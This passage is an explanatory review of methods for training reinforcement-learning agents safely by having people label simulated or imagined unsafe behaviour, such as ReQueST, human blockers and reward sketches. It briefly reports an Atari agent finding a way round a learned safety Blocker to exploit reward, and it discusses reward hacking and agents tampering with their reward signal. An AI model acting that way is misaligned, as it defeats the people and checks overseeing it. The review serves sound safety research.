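# Labelling Simulated and Imagined Behaviour Instead of Real Unsafe Behaviour

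## What does it mean to label behaviour that never happened?

Reinforcement learning trains an agent, such as a robot or a game-playing program, by trial and error. The agent acts, receives a number called a reward, and changes its behaviour to collect more of it. It therefore discovers that an action is harmful by taking it. Rahtz, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments Using Human Feedback*, give the example of a car that must go off a cliff before the agent can learn to stay away from cliffs. This is acceptable in a video game but not on a real road, and researchers call the difficulty the safe exploration problem. Labelling hypothetical behaviour is one proposed way to avoid it. A simulator or a learned model produces the dangerous behaviour, people mark what is wrong with it, and the agent learns from those marks before it acts in the real world.

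Human feedback alone does not remove the problem. A person usually judges recordings of what the agent has done, so the agent has to reach a dangerous state before anyone can object to it. Leike and Reddy (2019) pointed this out in *Learning human objectives by evaluating hypothetical behaviours*, giving the examples of a mobile robot in a ditch and an embarrassing email to one's boss.

### A robot near a ledge

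A delivery robot works on a loading dock with an open ledge. A *state* is the situation at one moment, described by the robot's position and speed or just by what its camera shows. An *action* is a motor command. A *policy* is the rule that picks an action in each state, usually with some randomness. A *trajectory* is a sequence of states and actions. A *rollout* is a trajectory that comes from running a policy or a list of actions. A *hypothetical trajectory* comes from a simulator or model, and no real robot executes it.

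An *unsafe state* is one that the people responsible for the robot want it never to enter. Those people partly decide which states count as unsafe. *Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models* (Kazantzidis, Norman and colleagues, 2026) suggests that if a state would be catastrophic, such as a car going over a cliff, the states "close to the cliff" should also count as unsafe, because people can still observe those under controlled conditions.

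Writing a formula for every way of getting too near a ledge is hard, so researchers train a network on human judgements. A *reward model* predicts how good or bad a state or trajectory is overall. A *cost model* predicts only whether it is unsafe, or how unsafe it is. The difference matters when speed and safety conflict. Suppose a short cut along the ledge earns 2 points per trip, a fall loses 100, and the robot falls once in a hundred trips. The expected loss from falls is only 1 point per trip, so an agent that maximises reward takes the short cut.

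A separate cost model lets the designer set a limit. *Safety through feedback in Constrained RL* (Chirra, Varakantham and Paruchuri, 2024) states the problem as a constrained Markov decision process, where the goal is to find the policy with the highest expected reward among those whose expected cumulative cost stays at or below a threshold. If cost is the number of falls and the threshold is one fall per thousand trips, the limit rules out the short cut but still permits that one fall. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) points out that, in general, a budget on expected cost guarantees nothing about any individual trajectory.

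### Three ways to get a safety label

The most direct way to label behaviour is to let the robot run and then judge what it did. In the method of Chirra and colleagues, an evaluator watches a whole trajectory from the current policy and then labels consecutive segments of it. A segment counts as unsafe if it contains even one unsafe state, so the cost model has to be trained without labels showing which state that was. In principle, the probability that a segment is safe is the product of the probabilities for its states, but over a long segment that product approaches zero and training becomes unstable. The method therefore gives every state the label of its segment and trains an ordinary classifier. This classifier will mark a harmless stretch of floor as unsafe if the robot mostly crosses it on the way to a fall. If the feedback covers every state, the only errors will be safe states marked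 as unsafe.

The method cannot produce an unsafe label without an unsafe run. The same is true of *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference* (2026), which trains a cost model on trajectories from an existing agent and then refines it on a smaller set that the new policy generates during training. This is fine in a simulator, but on a real dock each label of a fall requires an actual fall.

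A human can also label actions before the agent takes them. In *Trial without Error*, Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) had a human watch each state and each action the agent proposed. If the action would have been catastrophic, the human substituted a safe one and the agent received a penalty. The human's decisions to block or allow actions became labels for training a "Blocker", a classifier that took over once it imitated the human well enough.

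They tested this on three Atari games, in which they declared certain outcomes catastrophic, with 4.5 hours of human oversight. In Pong, where the paddle had to stay away from the bottom of the screen, and Space Invaders, where the agent had to avoid shooting its own barriers, the agents learned to play well with no catastrophes. In Road Runner, where the agent was not supposed to die on the first level, the death rate fell fifty-fold, from 0.005 per frame to 0.0001. An earlier Blocker for that game had failed. Dying at the right moment let the agent replay the level for more points, and after 16 million frames it found a way of dying in the top right corner of the screen that the Blocker didn't prevent, probably because the position looked too unlike the training examples.

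The guard also has to stay in place. When Saunders and colleagues only penalised catastrophes instead of blocking them, the agents never completely stopped causing them. In Pong, this was because the network forgot what it had learned and had to repeat the mistake to relearn it.

Then there is the human time. Saunders and colleagues estimate it as

C = t × ρ × N

where t is the time a person needs per observation, ρ is the number of observations for each catastrophic one, and N is the number of catastrophic examples that the Blocker needs. For Pong, 0.8 seconds × 166 × 120 comes to a little over four hours. But ρ was low only because a fresh agent blunders constantly. Once the agent had learned to avoid the danger, ρ rose to about 100,000, and at that rate the same 120 examples would have taken 110 days. For Montezuma's Revenge, a game with ledges to fall from in many different rooms, they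 put the watching at a year or more. The better the agent behaves, the longer the guard waits for something to label.

*PARENTING* (Frye and Feige, 2019) offers a rough comparison between judging behaviour afterwards and guiding it beforehand. Its agent crossed a small grid world with water it could drown in. Before reaching the best policy, the agent died about 2,300 times with ordinary reinforcement learning, 47 times with feedback on recorded clips, and 0.6 times on average when it almost always asked before acting in unfamiliar surroundings. The "parent" was a program with perfect judgement, so real people would presumably do worse.

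According to *UniIntervene++* (2026), most human-in-the-loop robot systems still rely on the operator to monitor the robot, decide when to intervene and make the correction. The paper proposes giving these jobs to a learned intervention agent, with human takeover as a backstop.

The remaining option is to judge hypothetical trajectories. The labeller watches a simulated robot go over the ledge and can replay the clip. In the formula above, ρ no longer depends on how often a learning agent happens to make a mistake, because a person or an algorithm can steer the simulated robot at the edge. In 2017, Saunders and colleagues expected human behaviour, where safety matters most, to be hard to simulate. But they also thought that an agent with a good model of the world might learn which actions are catastrophic without trying them, much as chemists avoid substances nobody has ever been exposed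 to.

### From data to deployment

Reddy, Dragan and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior*, set out the basic pipeline with an algorithm named ReQueST, and later work mostly varies its steps. For the robot on the dock it would run like this:

1. Gather data on how the environment behaves, for instance logs of the robot driving about. The logs need no rewards or safety labels.
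2. Train a model on the logs that predicts the next state from the current state and an action, or have engineers build a simulator.
3. Generate trajectories in the model, including some that go over the ledge.
4. Have people label them.
5. Fit a reward model or cost model to the labels. Many methods then return to step 3, so that new trajectories expose the mistakes of the current reward model.
6. Deploy the robot.

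The robot usually acts by model predictive control. It simulates many action sequences in the learned model, scores each with the reward model, executes the start of the best one and then plans again. Kazantzidis and colleagues use this method in one of the newest versions of the pipeline, which skips the return to step 3. In their version, a person drives around inside the learned model for a few minutes, deliberately visiting unsafe states, and then judges pairs of clips from those drives.

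When the deployed robot plans using the model of the environment, the same model supplies the scenes for labelling and later forecasts the consequences of real actions. If it wrongly predicts that the robot will stop at the edge, the labeller never sees the fall, and the planner's forecasts omit it too.

### Where the trajectories come from

To build a simulator by hand, people have to specify the shapes, masses, friction and laws of contact. *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues, 2025) reports that most simulators treat bodies as perfectly rigid, simplify contact to keep the computation fast, rarely model batteries, and reduce humans to agents with predefined motions. A policy can score well by exploiting such inaccuracies, and the result may look fine to a labeller. *Data Pyramid for Embodied Manipulation* (2026) warns of simulated trajectories that are visually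 plausible but do not match the dynamics of real execution. On the dock, a simulator with the wrong friction for wet steel would show the robot braking in time when the real robot would not. The strength of this approach is that nobody has to record a fall, because the equations already include gravity. But someone still has to think of a hazard before they can build it in.

A learned world model needs no equations, but it does need recorded trajectories that cover the states and actions in question, and it is likely to err where recordings are sparse. Dangerous outcomes tend to be missing from the recordings. In one *MiraBench* (2026) example, the instruction describes a robot failing to lift a milk carton, but the model's video shows the robot lifting it cleanly. *MiraBench* attributes this to training data that consisted mostly of successes. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *World Models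 Dream of Success*, found that four released robot world models predicted success-like outcomes for actions that had verifiably failed. This tendency, called *optimism bias*, is a problem here because the model is meant to show people failures.

Generative image, video and text models are trained on very large general datasets, so they can depict hazards that a particular robot has never encountered. They need a description of the scene and often a starting image. In *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety*, Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues (2025) took frames from videos of robots and people doing everyday tasks. They used one model to generate a dangerous edit, such as adding a small child next to the robot, and an image model to make the edit. The first model then generated instructions for the robot, and people voted on which were undesirable. The researchers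 also made written scenarios from hospital injury reports. Neither a still image nor a written scenario simulates what happens next, so the labeller has to imagine the consequences.

Video models can replace conventional simulators, and they then serve as world models. In *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator*, the Gemini Robotics Team at Google DeepMind (2025) tuned a general video model on robot data to predict future frames from a starting image and a sequence of robot poses. They objected to conventional simulators because someone has to make every object, soft objects and humans are hard to simulate, and matching the look of the real cameras can take months. With the video model, they could edit a hazard into a photograph and run the robot's policy from there. A video model's errors are harder to predict than a physics engine's because nobody wrote down the physics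 it uses.

### What has to hold

This approach works only if the model shows the hazard as it would really occur and the labeller recognises it. If the video shows the robot stopping at the edge of the dock when a real robot would go over, a careful labeller will mark the clip as safe. Hiring better labellers will not help, because the label correctly describes what the video shows. Visible glitches might make a person suspicious, but the milk-carton video in *MiraBench* had none.

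Rahtz and colleagues say they assume only that a human can tell when a trajectory contains an unsafe state or is heading towards one. They think this is reasonable for present tasks but may be too strong for future systems, which might interfere with their own reward signal in ways that people cannot detect. Their discussion shows that the method also depends on there being nearly unsafe states to label. A robot rolling towards a ledge passes through many of these. But a porcelain cup held over a stone floor is safe until the robot opens its grip, so there is almost nothing to label before the cup falls. They suggest collecting data with plastic cups and hoping that the model generalises to porcelain.

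The phrase "no unsafe training" can mean less than it seems to, because the agent may learn its reward model without a single accident while the data used to train its world model contains accidents. Reddy and colleagues acknowledge that although their method only simulates visits to unsafe states, the random exploration used to train the generative model may visit real ones. They argue that one round of this exploration can serve many later tasks. In the experiments of Rahtz and colleagues, every safety violation during training was a mistake by a human contractor who was collecting trajectories that were supposed to be safe.

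Rahtz and colleagues tested whether those accidents are necessary by deleting every trajectory that contained an unsafe state, retraining the world model and collecting fresh labels on its output. The deployed agent was about as safe as before. Kazantzidis and colleagues nonetheless recommend that the data include past failures or controlled unsafe runs, such as a vehicle stopping gently against foam barriers. The two positions are compatible if the answer depends on the hazard. Where danger develops gradually and people can label the approach to it, the training data may not need to include any accidents. Where danger comes on suddenly, some real accidents are probably necessary.

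## How does an algorithm choose which imagined behaviour to show?

A world model of the loading dock could produce thousands of hypothetical drives overnight, but a labeller can judge perhaps a few hundred in a day. If an algorithm picks the drives at random, most will show a robot safely crossing bare concrete, and labelling them will add little information. So the algorithm needs an *acquisition function*, a score for how useful a label on a given trajectory would be.

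An algorithm can apply this score to a fixed pool of trajectories and show the labeller the highest-scoring ones. It can also use query synthesis, which means constructing a new trajectory that scores as high as possible. Synthesis suits the search for hazards, because a pool of careful drives contains no dangerous ones to select.

### Comparing two invented drives

In early work on query synthesis for robots, people compared trajectories instead of giving safety labels. In *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions* (Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues, 2017), a program generated pairs of trajectories for a simulated car moving among other cars. A person said which trajectory in each pair they preferred, and the program used the answers to infer what the person wanted.

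The method assumes that the person's reward for a trajectory ξ has a simple form:

R(ξ) = w · φ(ξ)

Here φ(ξ) is a list of measured features, which might include the car's speed or its distance from other cars, and w is a list of weights for how much the person cares about each feature. The program doesn't know w, so it keeps a probability distribution over the possible values and updates it after every answer. Bıyık and Sadigh (2018), in *Batch Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions*, write out the rule for choosing the next question. The program searches over the starting state, the actions of the other cars and two action sequences for the car itself, and looks for the pair of trajectories A and B that maximises

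min{ E[1 − P(A | w)], E[1 − P(B | w)] }

P(A | w) is the probability that a person with weights w picks A, and E is an average over the current distribution of w. If the person picks A, every w that predicted B loses probability, and the first term measures the total loss. Maximising the smaller of the two terms selects a question that eliminates a good share of wrong hypotheses whichever answer the person gives, hence the name "volume removal". In the driving simulation, Sadigh and colleagues found that the method learned the reward faster than methods that didn't choose their questions or didn't synthesise them.

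This method is slow, though, because the person has to wait while the computer solves an optimisation problem before each question. Bıyık and Sadigh therefore generated ten questions at a time from 500,000 randomly sampled pairs. The ten highest-scoring pairs tend to be near-duplicates, so one of their methods starts with the 200 best, then repeatedly finds the two most similar and discards the less informative one until ten remain. Working in batches requires more questions overall, because the program can't use the answer to one question to choose the others in the same batch.

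The formula can also give the highest possible score to a question that teaches nothing. P(A | w) and P(B | w) always add up to 1, so the smaller of the two averages can never exceed 0.5. If A and B are the same clip, everyone is equally likely to pick either, and both averages are exactly 0.5. Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019) proved this in *Asking Easy Questions* and concluded that volume removal works in practice only because the optimiser usually gets stuck before it finds the best solution.

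Near-identical clips cause trouble too. If a robot's speed could be anything from 0 to 10 metres per second, volume removal may ask whether the person prefers 4.9 or 5.1. That splits the hypotheses neatly in half, but nobody can see the difference. Bıyık and colleagues proposed scoring a question by its information gain instead:

H(answer) − E[ H(answer | w) ]

H is entropy, a measure of unpredictability that equals 1 bit for a fair coin and 0 for a certain outcome. The first term is the program's uncertainty about what the person will answer, and the second is the uncertainty the person would have about their own answer. Two identical clips score 1 − 1 = 0. A pair scores 1 − 0 = 1 if the person would firmly prefer A under half of the plausible weights and firmly prefer B under the other half. In simulations, the program learned faster with this rule than with volume removal, and users of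 a real robot arm rated its questions easier.

Nadagouda, Ahad and colleagues (2026), in *Active Query Synthesis for Preference Learning*, argue that two options can also be too different to compare. They assume that a person's judgement of an option gets noisier the further that option is from the person's ideal, so their algorithm synthesises pairs that are a moderate distance apart.

Comparisons of this kind have two limitations for safety. First, engineers have to list the features in advance, and if nobody lists the distance to the ledge, the robot cannot learn to keep away from it, however many comparisons people make. Second, the robot cannot learn from a preference whether either option was acceptable. A person who sees the robot go over the ledge in both clips may still prefer the one where it went over slowly.

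### How ReQueST builds a query

ReQueST (reward query synthesis via trajectory optimisation), an algorithm by Reddy and colleagues, closes both gaps. Labellers judge individual steps of a trajectory as safe or unsafe, and a neural network learns to predict those judgements without hand-picked features.

The algorithm starts with a generative model, which assigns a probability to every trajectory τ. For a given list of actions, this is

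p(τ) = p(s₀) × p(s₁ | s₀, a₀) × p(s₂ | s₁, a₁) × …

The first factor is the probability of the starting state. Each later factor is the probability of the next state, given the current state and action. For example, if a robot is commanded to go forward, the probability that it ends up slightly further forward is high, and the probability that it jumps ten metres sideways is close to zero. Leike and Reddy suggest training the model that estimates these probabilities on random trajectories or safe expert demonstrations. When the states are images, as in the video game Car Racing, one network compresses each image into a short list of numbers, and a network with a memory predicts how that list will change.

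Next comes the reward model, which sorts each step into one of three classes: good, neutral or unsafe. A step consists of a state s, an action a and the resulting state s′. ReQueST trains several networks on the same labels, which together make up an *ensemble*, and averages their predictions:

p(c | s, a, s′) = (1/m) × Σᵢ pᵢ(c | s, a, s′)

where c is the class, m is the number of networks and pᵢ is the prediction of network i. To plan, the agent needs a number, not a class. The designers therefore attach a fixed reward to each class, and the predicted reward R̂ is the average of those rewards, weighted by the predicted probabilities.

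Suppose the robot on the dock gets a reward of 1 for a good step, 0 for a neutral one and −10 for an unsafe one. A step with a 60% chance of being good and a 10% chance of being unsafe then has a predicted reward of 0.6 − 1 = −0.4, so the robot stands still instead. If the designers set the unsafe reward at −5, the predicted reward is +0.1 and the robot takes the step. The designers therefore still decide how much safety matters, even though the labellers decide which steps are unsafe. A separate cost model is meant to remove this difficulty.

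Finally, ReQueST constructs the trajectory that maximises

J(τ) + λ log p(τ)

J is the acquisition function, and λ ≥ 0 sets how much weight realism gets. Because the generative model and the reward networks are differentiable, the computer can work out how a small change to any part of the trajectory would change the total. It adjusts the whole trajectory in small steps until the total stops rising.

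Once the labeller has marked each step of the result, the algorithm retrains the networks and builds the next query. The loop ends informally, when the user is satisfied with the reward model. Bıyık and colleagues derived a formal stopping rule for their comparisons, which ends the questions once the expected value of another answer no longer outweighs the burden of asking. A ReQueST user has to decide largely from the queries they have seen, and a hazard that never came up in a query gives them no reason to continue.

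### The four acquisition functions

ReQueST builds four kinds of query, each with its own J. An *uncertainty query* looks for steps on which the networks in the ensemble make different predictions:

Jᵤ(τ) = Σ (1/m) × Σᵢ KL(pᵢ ‖ p)

The outer sum runs over the steps of the trajectory. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. Here it compares one network's prediction with the average prediction of all the networks. Suppose there are two networks, and for a step close to the ledge one predicts a 90% chance of "unsafe" and the other 10%, with the remaining probability on "neutral". The step scores 0.53 bits, whereas it would score zero if both networks predicted 50%.

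The score is deliberately zero when every network predicts 50%, because labellers themselves are probably split on such steps and one more label would settle little. A label is more useful when confident predictions conflict, because it will show which network is wrong. The formula is a form of information gain, since the average divergence equals the entropy of the averaged prediction minus the average entropy of the individual predictions.

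Measuring uncertainty by training many networks takes a lot of computation, and newer methods are designed to use less. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) trains a single network on a first batch of answers and finds the few directions in which its weights moved most. It then tracks uncertainty only along those directions, updating it after each new answer. But it picks questions from a fixed pool instead of synthesising them.

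A *high-reward query* maximises the predicted reward:

J₊(τ) = Σ R̂(s, a, s′)

The high-reward query is meant to catch reward hacking, where an agent collects high predicted reward for behaviour that nobody wants. If the dock robot's reward model scores any large brown rectangle as a delivered parcel, the query may show the robot parked in front of a stack of empty boxes. The labeller marks this as neutral, which corrects the error before a real robot can exploit it. After deployment, a planner will also search for behaviour with high predicted reward, so it makes sense to find these errors first.

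A *low-reward query* does the reverse:

J₋(τ) = −Σ R̂(s, a, s′)

The low-reward query produces the behaviour that the current reward model scores lowest. This gives the labeller plenty of unsafe examples, which random driving would rarely provide, and exposes false alarms. If the model treats a harmless yellow floor marking as the ledge, the query will show the robot driving onto the marking.

A *novelty query* ignores the predicted reward and looks for trajectories that differ from everything in the set D of trajectories that people have already labelled. In its simplest form, the score is an average distance:

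Jₙ(τ) = (1/|D|) × Σ d(τ, τ′)

where the sum runs over the trajectories τ′ in D, and d measures how far apart two trajectories are.

Novelty queries matter because the other scores depend on the reward model's own predictions. Suppose every network in the ensemble confidently rates the far end of the dock as neutral, because they all trained on the same labels and none came from there. Behaviour in that area gets a low uncertainty score because the predictions agree, and high-reward and low-reward queries favour behaviour with more extreme predicted rewards. If there is an open hatch at that end of the dock, only a novelty query is likely to find it.

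### Finding a trap on a map

Reddy and colleagues first tested this on a small navigation task. The agent moves around a square map with a goal region near the bottom left corner and a trap region near the top right. During training it starts at the bottom left, at (0, 0), close to the goal and far from the trap. In the test it starts at the top right, at (1, 1), and has to get round the trap to reach the goal.

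The change of starting point is deliberate, because an agent that learns from its own real behaviour finds the goal almost at once and then has little reason to explore further. The baselines had this weakness. One collected labels on random trajectories in the training environment, and another on trajectories that maximised the predicted reward.

ReQueST can place a query anywhere on the map, and the formulas for its four scores roughly determine where. At the start, the networks have trained on almost no labels, so their predictions across most of the map are arbitrary. Uncertainty queries land where those predictions conflict. High-reward and low-reward queries land on accidental peaks and dips in predicted reward, and most of the resulting labels are "neutral", which flattens those peaks and dips. Novelty queries move away from whatever people have already labelled, so they soon reach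 the far corner where the trap is.

Once a query lands in the trap and is labelled "unsafe", the networks predict low reward around that point, and low-reward queries cluster there. If the predicted trap is too large, some of these queries land outside the real one, and their labels shrink the prediction. The networks' predictions soon match in the middle of the trap but still differ at its border, so uncertainty queries gather there. The same happens around the goal, where high-reward queries cluster in the interior and test whether the predicted goal extends past the real one. Novelty queries continue to sample areas the other queries miss.

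By the end, the reward model correctly classified every unsafe state. The agents trained with the baseline methods failed 75% of the time. In Leike and Reddy's charts, ReQueST's crash rate in the test environment falls from about 0.9 to nearly zero as the number of queries grows, while the baselines' rates stay between 0.7 and 0.9. The maps of predicted reward explain the gap, because the baseline's map has no penalty region where the trap is.

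A model that classified the whole map as unsafe would also catch every unsafe state, so the detection rate means little without a measure of how often the agent did its job. ReQueST's agent reached the goal in roughly 60% to 80% of test runs, while a baseline that used a random policy never reached it. The agent hardly ever crashed, so a fifth or more of its runs apparently ended in neither the trap nor the goal. On a loading dock, that would mean a late parcel, which is much better than a fall over the ledge.

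### How realistic should a query be?

The term λ log p(τ) pulls each query towards trajectories that are likely under the generative model. Without it, the optimiser could produce any trajectory that scores well, however unlikely. The following table uses made-up numbers for three clips of the dock robot to show how λ changes which one scores highest.

| Clip | J | log p | Total at λ = 0 | Total at λ = 0.1 | Total at λ = 0.3 |
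|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot appears in mid-air beyond the ledge | 0.9 | −8 | **0.9** | 0.1 | −1.5 |
| Robot rolls along the lip of the ledge | 0.5 | −3 | 0.5 | **0.2** | −0.4 |
| Robot crosses the middle of the floor | 0.1 | −1 | 0.1 | 0.0 | **−0.2** |

When λ is 0, the labeller sees a robot hanging in the air. At 0.1 they see a close call, and at 0.3 they see bare concrete again. The close call is probably the most useful of the three clips.

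The table also shows a weakness of using probability to measure realism. A trajectory can have a low probability because it breaks the laws of physics or because it is merely uncommon in the data. A robot at the edge of the ledge is physically possible, but it will be rare in data recorded by careful people. A large λ therefore penalises the clips needed for safety labelling.

ReQueST has a stricter setting, which Reddy and colleagues write as λ = ∞. It works as a constraint rather than a literal infinite weight, which would make the algorithm ignore J and show the single most likely trajectory. The search adjusts the actions and the dynamics model predicts the resulting states, so every clip is feasible according to the model, though it may be rare. For example, a clip can show a car swerving straight off the road, provided that the swerve follows from the steering.

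The best value of λ was very different in the two main tasks. In navigation it was zero, as one would expect. Reddy and colleagues had set up that comparison as a sanity check. A state in that task is essentially a position on the map, the agent could be at any position, and the simulated labeller can classify all of them. Requiring realistic queries therefore has no benefit, and would only keep them near the training start, far from the trap.

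In Car Racing, where the agent has to cover as many patches of road as possible and stay off the grass, fully feasible trajectories worked best. Each state is an image compressed into a list of numbers, and most such lists don't correspond to any view a driver could have. An unconstrained optimiser can choose these lists and use up the available labels on states the agent will never encounter.

On their project page, Reddy, Dragan and colleagues describe the driving behaviour that each type of query produces. With the realistic setting, the high-reward query shows the car following the road through a bend, the low-reward query shows it leaving the road as fast as it can, and the uncertainty query shows it driving to the edge of the road and slowing down. The novelty query shows the car standing still, presumably because most of the labelled clips showed it moving. When they gave up realism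 to get more informative queries, the first three behaviours became more extreme but stayed recognisable, while the novelty query instead showed the car heading for the white void beyond the edge of the map. A program can classify a clip like that, but it is much less clear how a human should label it.

### What each kind of query contributed

ReQueST also beat the baselines in Car Racing. Its reward peaked at about 1,700 in Leike and Reddy's charts, while the baselines stayed below 1,000. So the approach worked with images as well as map positions, at least in a game with simple graphics and only one car.

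Reddy and colleagues then removed individual kinds of query to see which ones mattered. In Car Racing, dropping the low-reward queries did the most damage. The descriptions on the project page suggest why. The high-reward query stays on the road, the uncertainty query stops near its edge, and the realistic novelty query doesn't move. Only the low-reward query drives properly onto the grass, so without it the reward model may see too few examples of what it is supposed to avoid. (These clips come from a fully trained reward model, and queries from an early one would be messier.)

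This is encouraging for safety, because deliberately imagining bad behaviour improved the final agent and didn't just make it more cautious. But Leike and Reddy report that the value of each kind of query depended on the task and on how much data people had already labelled, so the result is not a general ranking. Rahtz and colleagues, who later used real labellers, kept only the high-reward and low-reward queries, and used them after a first round of 500 clips with random actions.

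The low-reward query is also limited to targeting what the reward model already predicts to be bad. In Car Racing, grass lies on both sides of the road, so even a random drive will hit it and get the first "unsafe" label. After that, the query can target the grass. But a hazard that occupies a tiny part of the state space may never get its first label, in which case the query will keep returning to the grass.

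### How far the results reach

According to the documentation for the released *ReQueST* code, all the labels in these experiments came from a "synthetic oracle", a program that stood in for the user. Unlike a person's labels, the program's aren't affected by boredom or blurred images, and it can classify an impossible scene as easily as an ordinary one. The results therefore show that the algorithm can find informative trajectories, but not that people could label them correctly. This matters most for the navigation result, because the best setting there put no weight on realism.

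The navigation task didn't test the world model either. Reddy and colleagues hard-coded the rules of movement, so each hypothetical step showed correctly where an action would lead. Each query was also only one step long, so small prediction errors could not build up. The perfect detection rate therefore shows that the method can find and learn the boundary of a trap when the simulation is exact. Car Racing tests the whole pipeline better because its dynamics model was learned from data, but the evidence there is a higher score rather than a perfect safety record.

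Being able to place the agent anywhere makes a square map easy to explore. If each side is divided into ten, a hundred well-placed queries put a label in every cell. Dividing the range of each joint in a six-joint robot arm into ten gives a million cells, without counting the objects around the arm. The gradient search and the four acquisition functions are meant to avoid such exhaustive coverage, but the navigation task is too small to show whether they succeed.

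When the simulated world is more complex, someone also has to decide what the surroundings contain. The algorithm can't generate a question about a forklift if no starting state includes one. *CRED* (2026) describes a method that treats the surroundings as part of the query. An outer search varies the environment, and an inner search looks for the most informative trajectories in each one. In a user study with tabletop and navigation tasks, people found its questions easier to answer and reported a lower mental workload. However, the nested search takes a lot of computation, and the labels are preferences, so the method still has to be adapted before it can mark anything as unsafe.

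The most important qualification is that ReQueST's advantage depended on a change of starting point between training and test. When Reddy and colleagues ran the comparison without this change, ReQueST did no better than labelling real trajectories, and sometimes did worse. This is not very surprising, because if the agent is tested under the conditions in which it trained, its real trajectories already cover the states that matter, and labels on remote parts of the map are wasted.

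The shifted test is realistic, since robots do get moved to new buildings. But the advantage in navigation was so large because the layout left the baselines almost no chance of encountering the trap before the test, so it would be a mistake to expect the same margin elsewhere.

The unshifted comparison measures only how well the final agent performs, not how many real crashes happened during its training. If the two agents perform equally well, ReQueST is still the better choice wherever a crash does real damage. If ReQueST's agent performs worse, its owners have to decide how many training crashes they would accept to get a better driver.

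## Can people train a safe agent from imagined video?

In ReQueST's early experiments, a program supplied the labels and the scenes were simple and two-dimensional. Rahtz and colleagues tested whether the method still works in a three-dimensional world when all the data comes from people. Contractors explored the environment to provide data for the world model, and contractors then judged the video it imagined. *Avoiding Unsafe States in 3D Environments using Human Feedback*, the announcement of the work, compares this to how people use imagination to learn about dangers without exposing anyone to them. The resulting agent was much safer than a standard one and somewhat worse at its task.

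The "real" environment was a computer game built in the Unity engine, so no robot was at risk. It counts as real here because the agent was not supposed to practise in it.

### Apples, cliffs and red blocks

The agent sees a small colour image from its own viewpoint and can move forwards, move backwards and turn. It must eat three apples by moving close to them. Two lie in the open, and the third is behind a gate that opens when the agent steps on a button. An episode ends when the agent eats the third apple or after 900 steps (about 15 seconds). The starting point, the colours and the positions of the two open apples vary between episodes.

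In the cliff-edge variant, the arena has no walls, so the agent can fall off the side, which is unsafe and ends the episode. In the dangerous-blocks variant, the arena contains two red blocks, and the distance between them determines the reward the environment sends to the agent. Touching a block is unsafe because it interferes with that reward.

Each variant comes in three sizes. The apples are always equally far from the agent's starting point, but in a larger arena the edges or blocks are further away, which makes it easier to stay safe.

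### Learning the arena from people

Twenty contractors spent eight hours each moving around the arena and produced about 15,000 trajectories. Their instructions were to visit every area, look at things from many angles and sometimes leave the apples alone, without falling or touching a block. If they had walked straight to the apples every time, the world model would have had little data on the rest of the arena.

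The work was dull, and its quality varied. Some contractors stood idle or walked in a straight line for much of an episode, so Rahtz and colleagues checked how often this happened before using the data.

Like the Car Racing model, the world model compresses images into a list of numbers and predicts how that list changes. A decoder turns the predicted list back into an image. Training has the model predict up to 150 steps ahead and reduces the average squared difference between predicted and actual pixels. Scoring distant predictions as well as the next frame helps long clips stay coherent.

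Rahtz and colleagues also chose starting positions that suited the model. The agent always started facing the centre, so that the first image was likely to show both open apples. In the blocks variant, it could start only where the red blocks were likely to be in view, because otherwise the model generated blocks in arbitrary places. A delivery robot usually won't start with every hazard in view.

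### Drawing a curve over a clip

The contractors gave their judgements as *reward sketches*. A labeller draws a curve beneath a video, and the curve's height at each moment shows how well the agent is doing. The video plays forwards or backwards as the cursor moves, so the labeller can revise the curve until it looks right. Cabi, Gómez Colmenarejo and colleagues introduced the technique for robot arms that lift and stack objects in *Scaling data-driven robotics with reward sketching and batch reinforcement learning* (2019). They found that one person could label hundreds of frames a minute.

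Rahtz and colleagues gave their contractors a fixed scale, which they later converted to values between −1 and 1:

| What the clip shows | Height of the curve |
|---|---|
| No apple in view | 0 |
| An apple far away | 2.5 |
| An apple close by | 5 |
| The agent moving closer to it | 7.5 |
| An apple very close | 10 |
| The agent too close to the edge or a block | −10 |

Danger took priority over apples, and the contractors could not use any height between 0 and −10. A sketch therefore gives graded information about the apples but only a yes-or-no label for safety. The unsafe label also covers a margin around the hazard, because the curve has to drop before the agent falls.

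Cabi and colleagues had noticed that people drawing such curves agreed on which of two moments in an episode was better, but often not on the overall scale. One person might draw 0.5 and 0.9 where another would draw 0.3 and 0.6. Cabi's team therefore trained their network mainly on the order of frames within an episode. If the sketch put one frame more than 0.2 above another, they trained the network to score it at least 0.1 higher. Rahtz and colleagues instead trained their network to reproduce the heights, which made errors in the exact heights matter more, and asked contractors to be consistent across videos.

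In the first round of labelling, one contractor spent eight hours sketching 500 clips of random actions. In the second, one contractor spent two hours sketching 200 clips that the algorithm had synthesised to have a very high or very low predicted reward. That makes 10 person-hours for 700 sketches, or about 50 seconds each. Rahtz and colleagues also say a sketch takes about 90 seconds, which would bring the total to 17.5 hours. On either figure, labelling was a small part of the human work, most of which went into exploration.

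These totals probably understate the effort. They seem to cover a single arena, and Rahtz and colleagues trained a separate world model for each of the six arenas. Very few people provided the labels, and the researchers used their expertise to correct some of them. They trained a small reward model, fixed mistakes in the sketches it fitted worst, and repeated the process until they found no more.

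More labels would not have helped much, since the agent's performance stopped improving after roughly 250 sketches. The world model's error, by contrast, kept falling smoothly with more training data.

To test whether the sketched curves helped, Rahtz and colleagues repeated the procedure with the original ReQueST labels of good, neutral and unsafe. The resulting agent barely managed to eat one apple consistently. Only about 10 of the 500 random clips showed the agent eating an apple, so the reward model had very few examples of success. Sketches are more informative because they also reward getting closer. This is evidence that sketches help an agent learn its task, but it is little evidence about whether they help it learn about danger, because the contractors marked danger in an all-or-nothing way in both cases.

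### From curves to actions

The reward model takes one imagined image at a time and predicts the height of the curve. An agent that maximised this prediction would walk up to an apple and stand there, because the curve drops to zero once the apple disappears. Rahtz and colleagues therefore wrote a rule that added a bonus of 100 points whenever the predicted reward reached at least 0.7 and then fell to 0.1 or less within 15 steps. This pattern was supposed to mean that the agent had eaten an apple.

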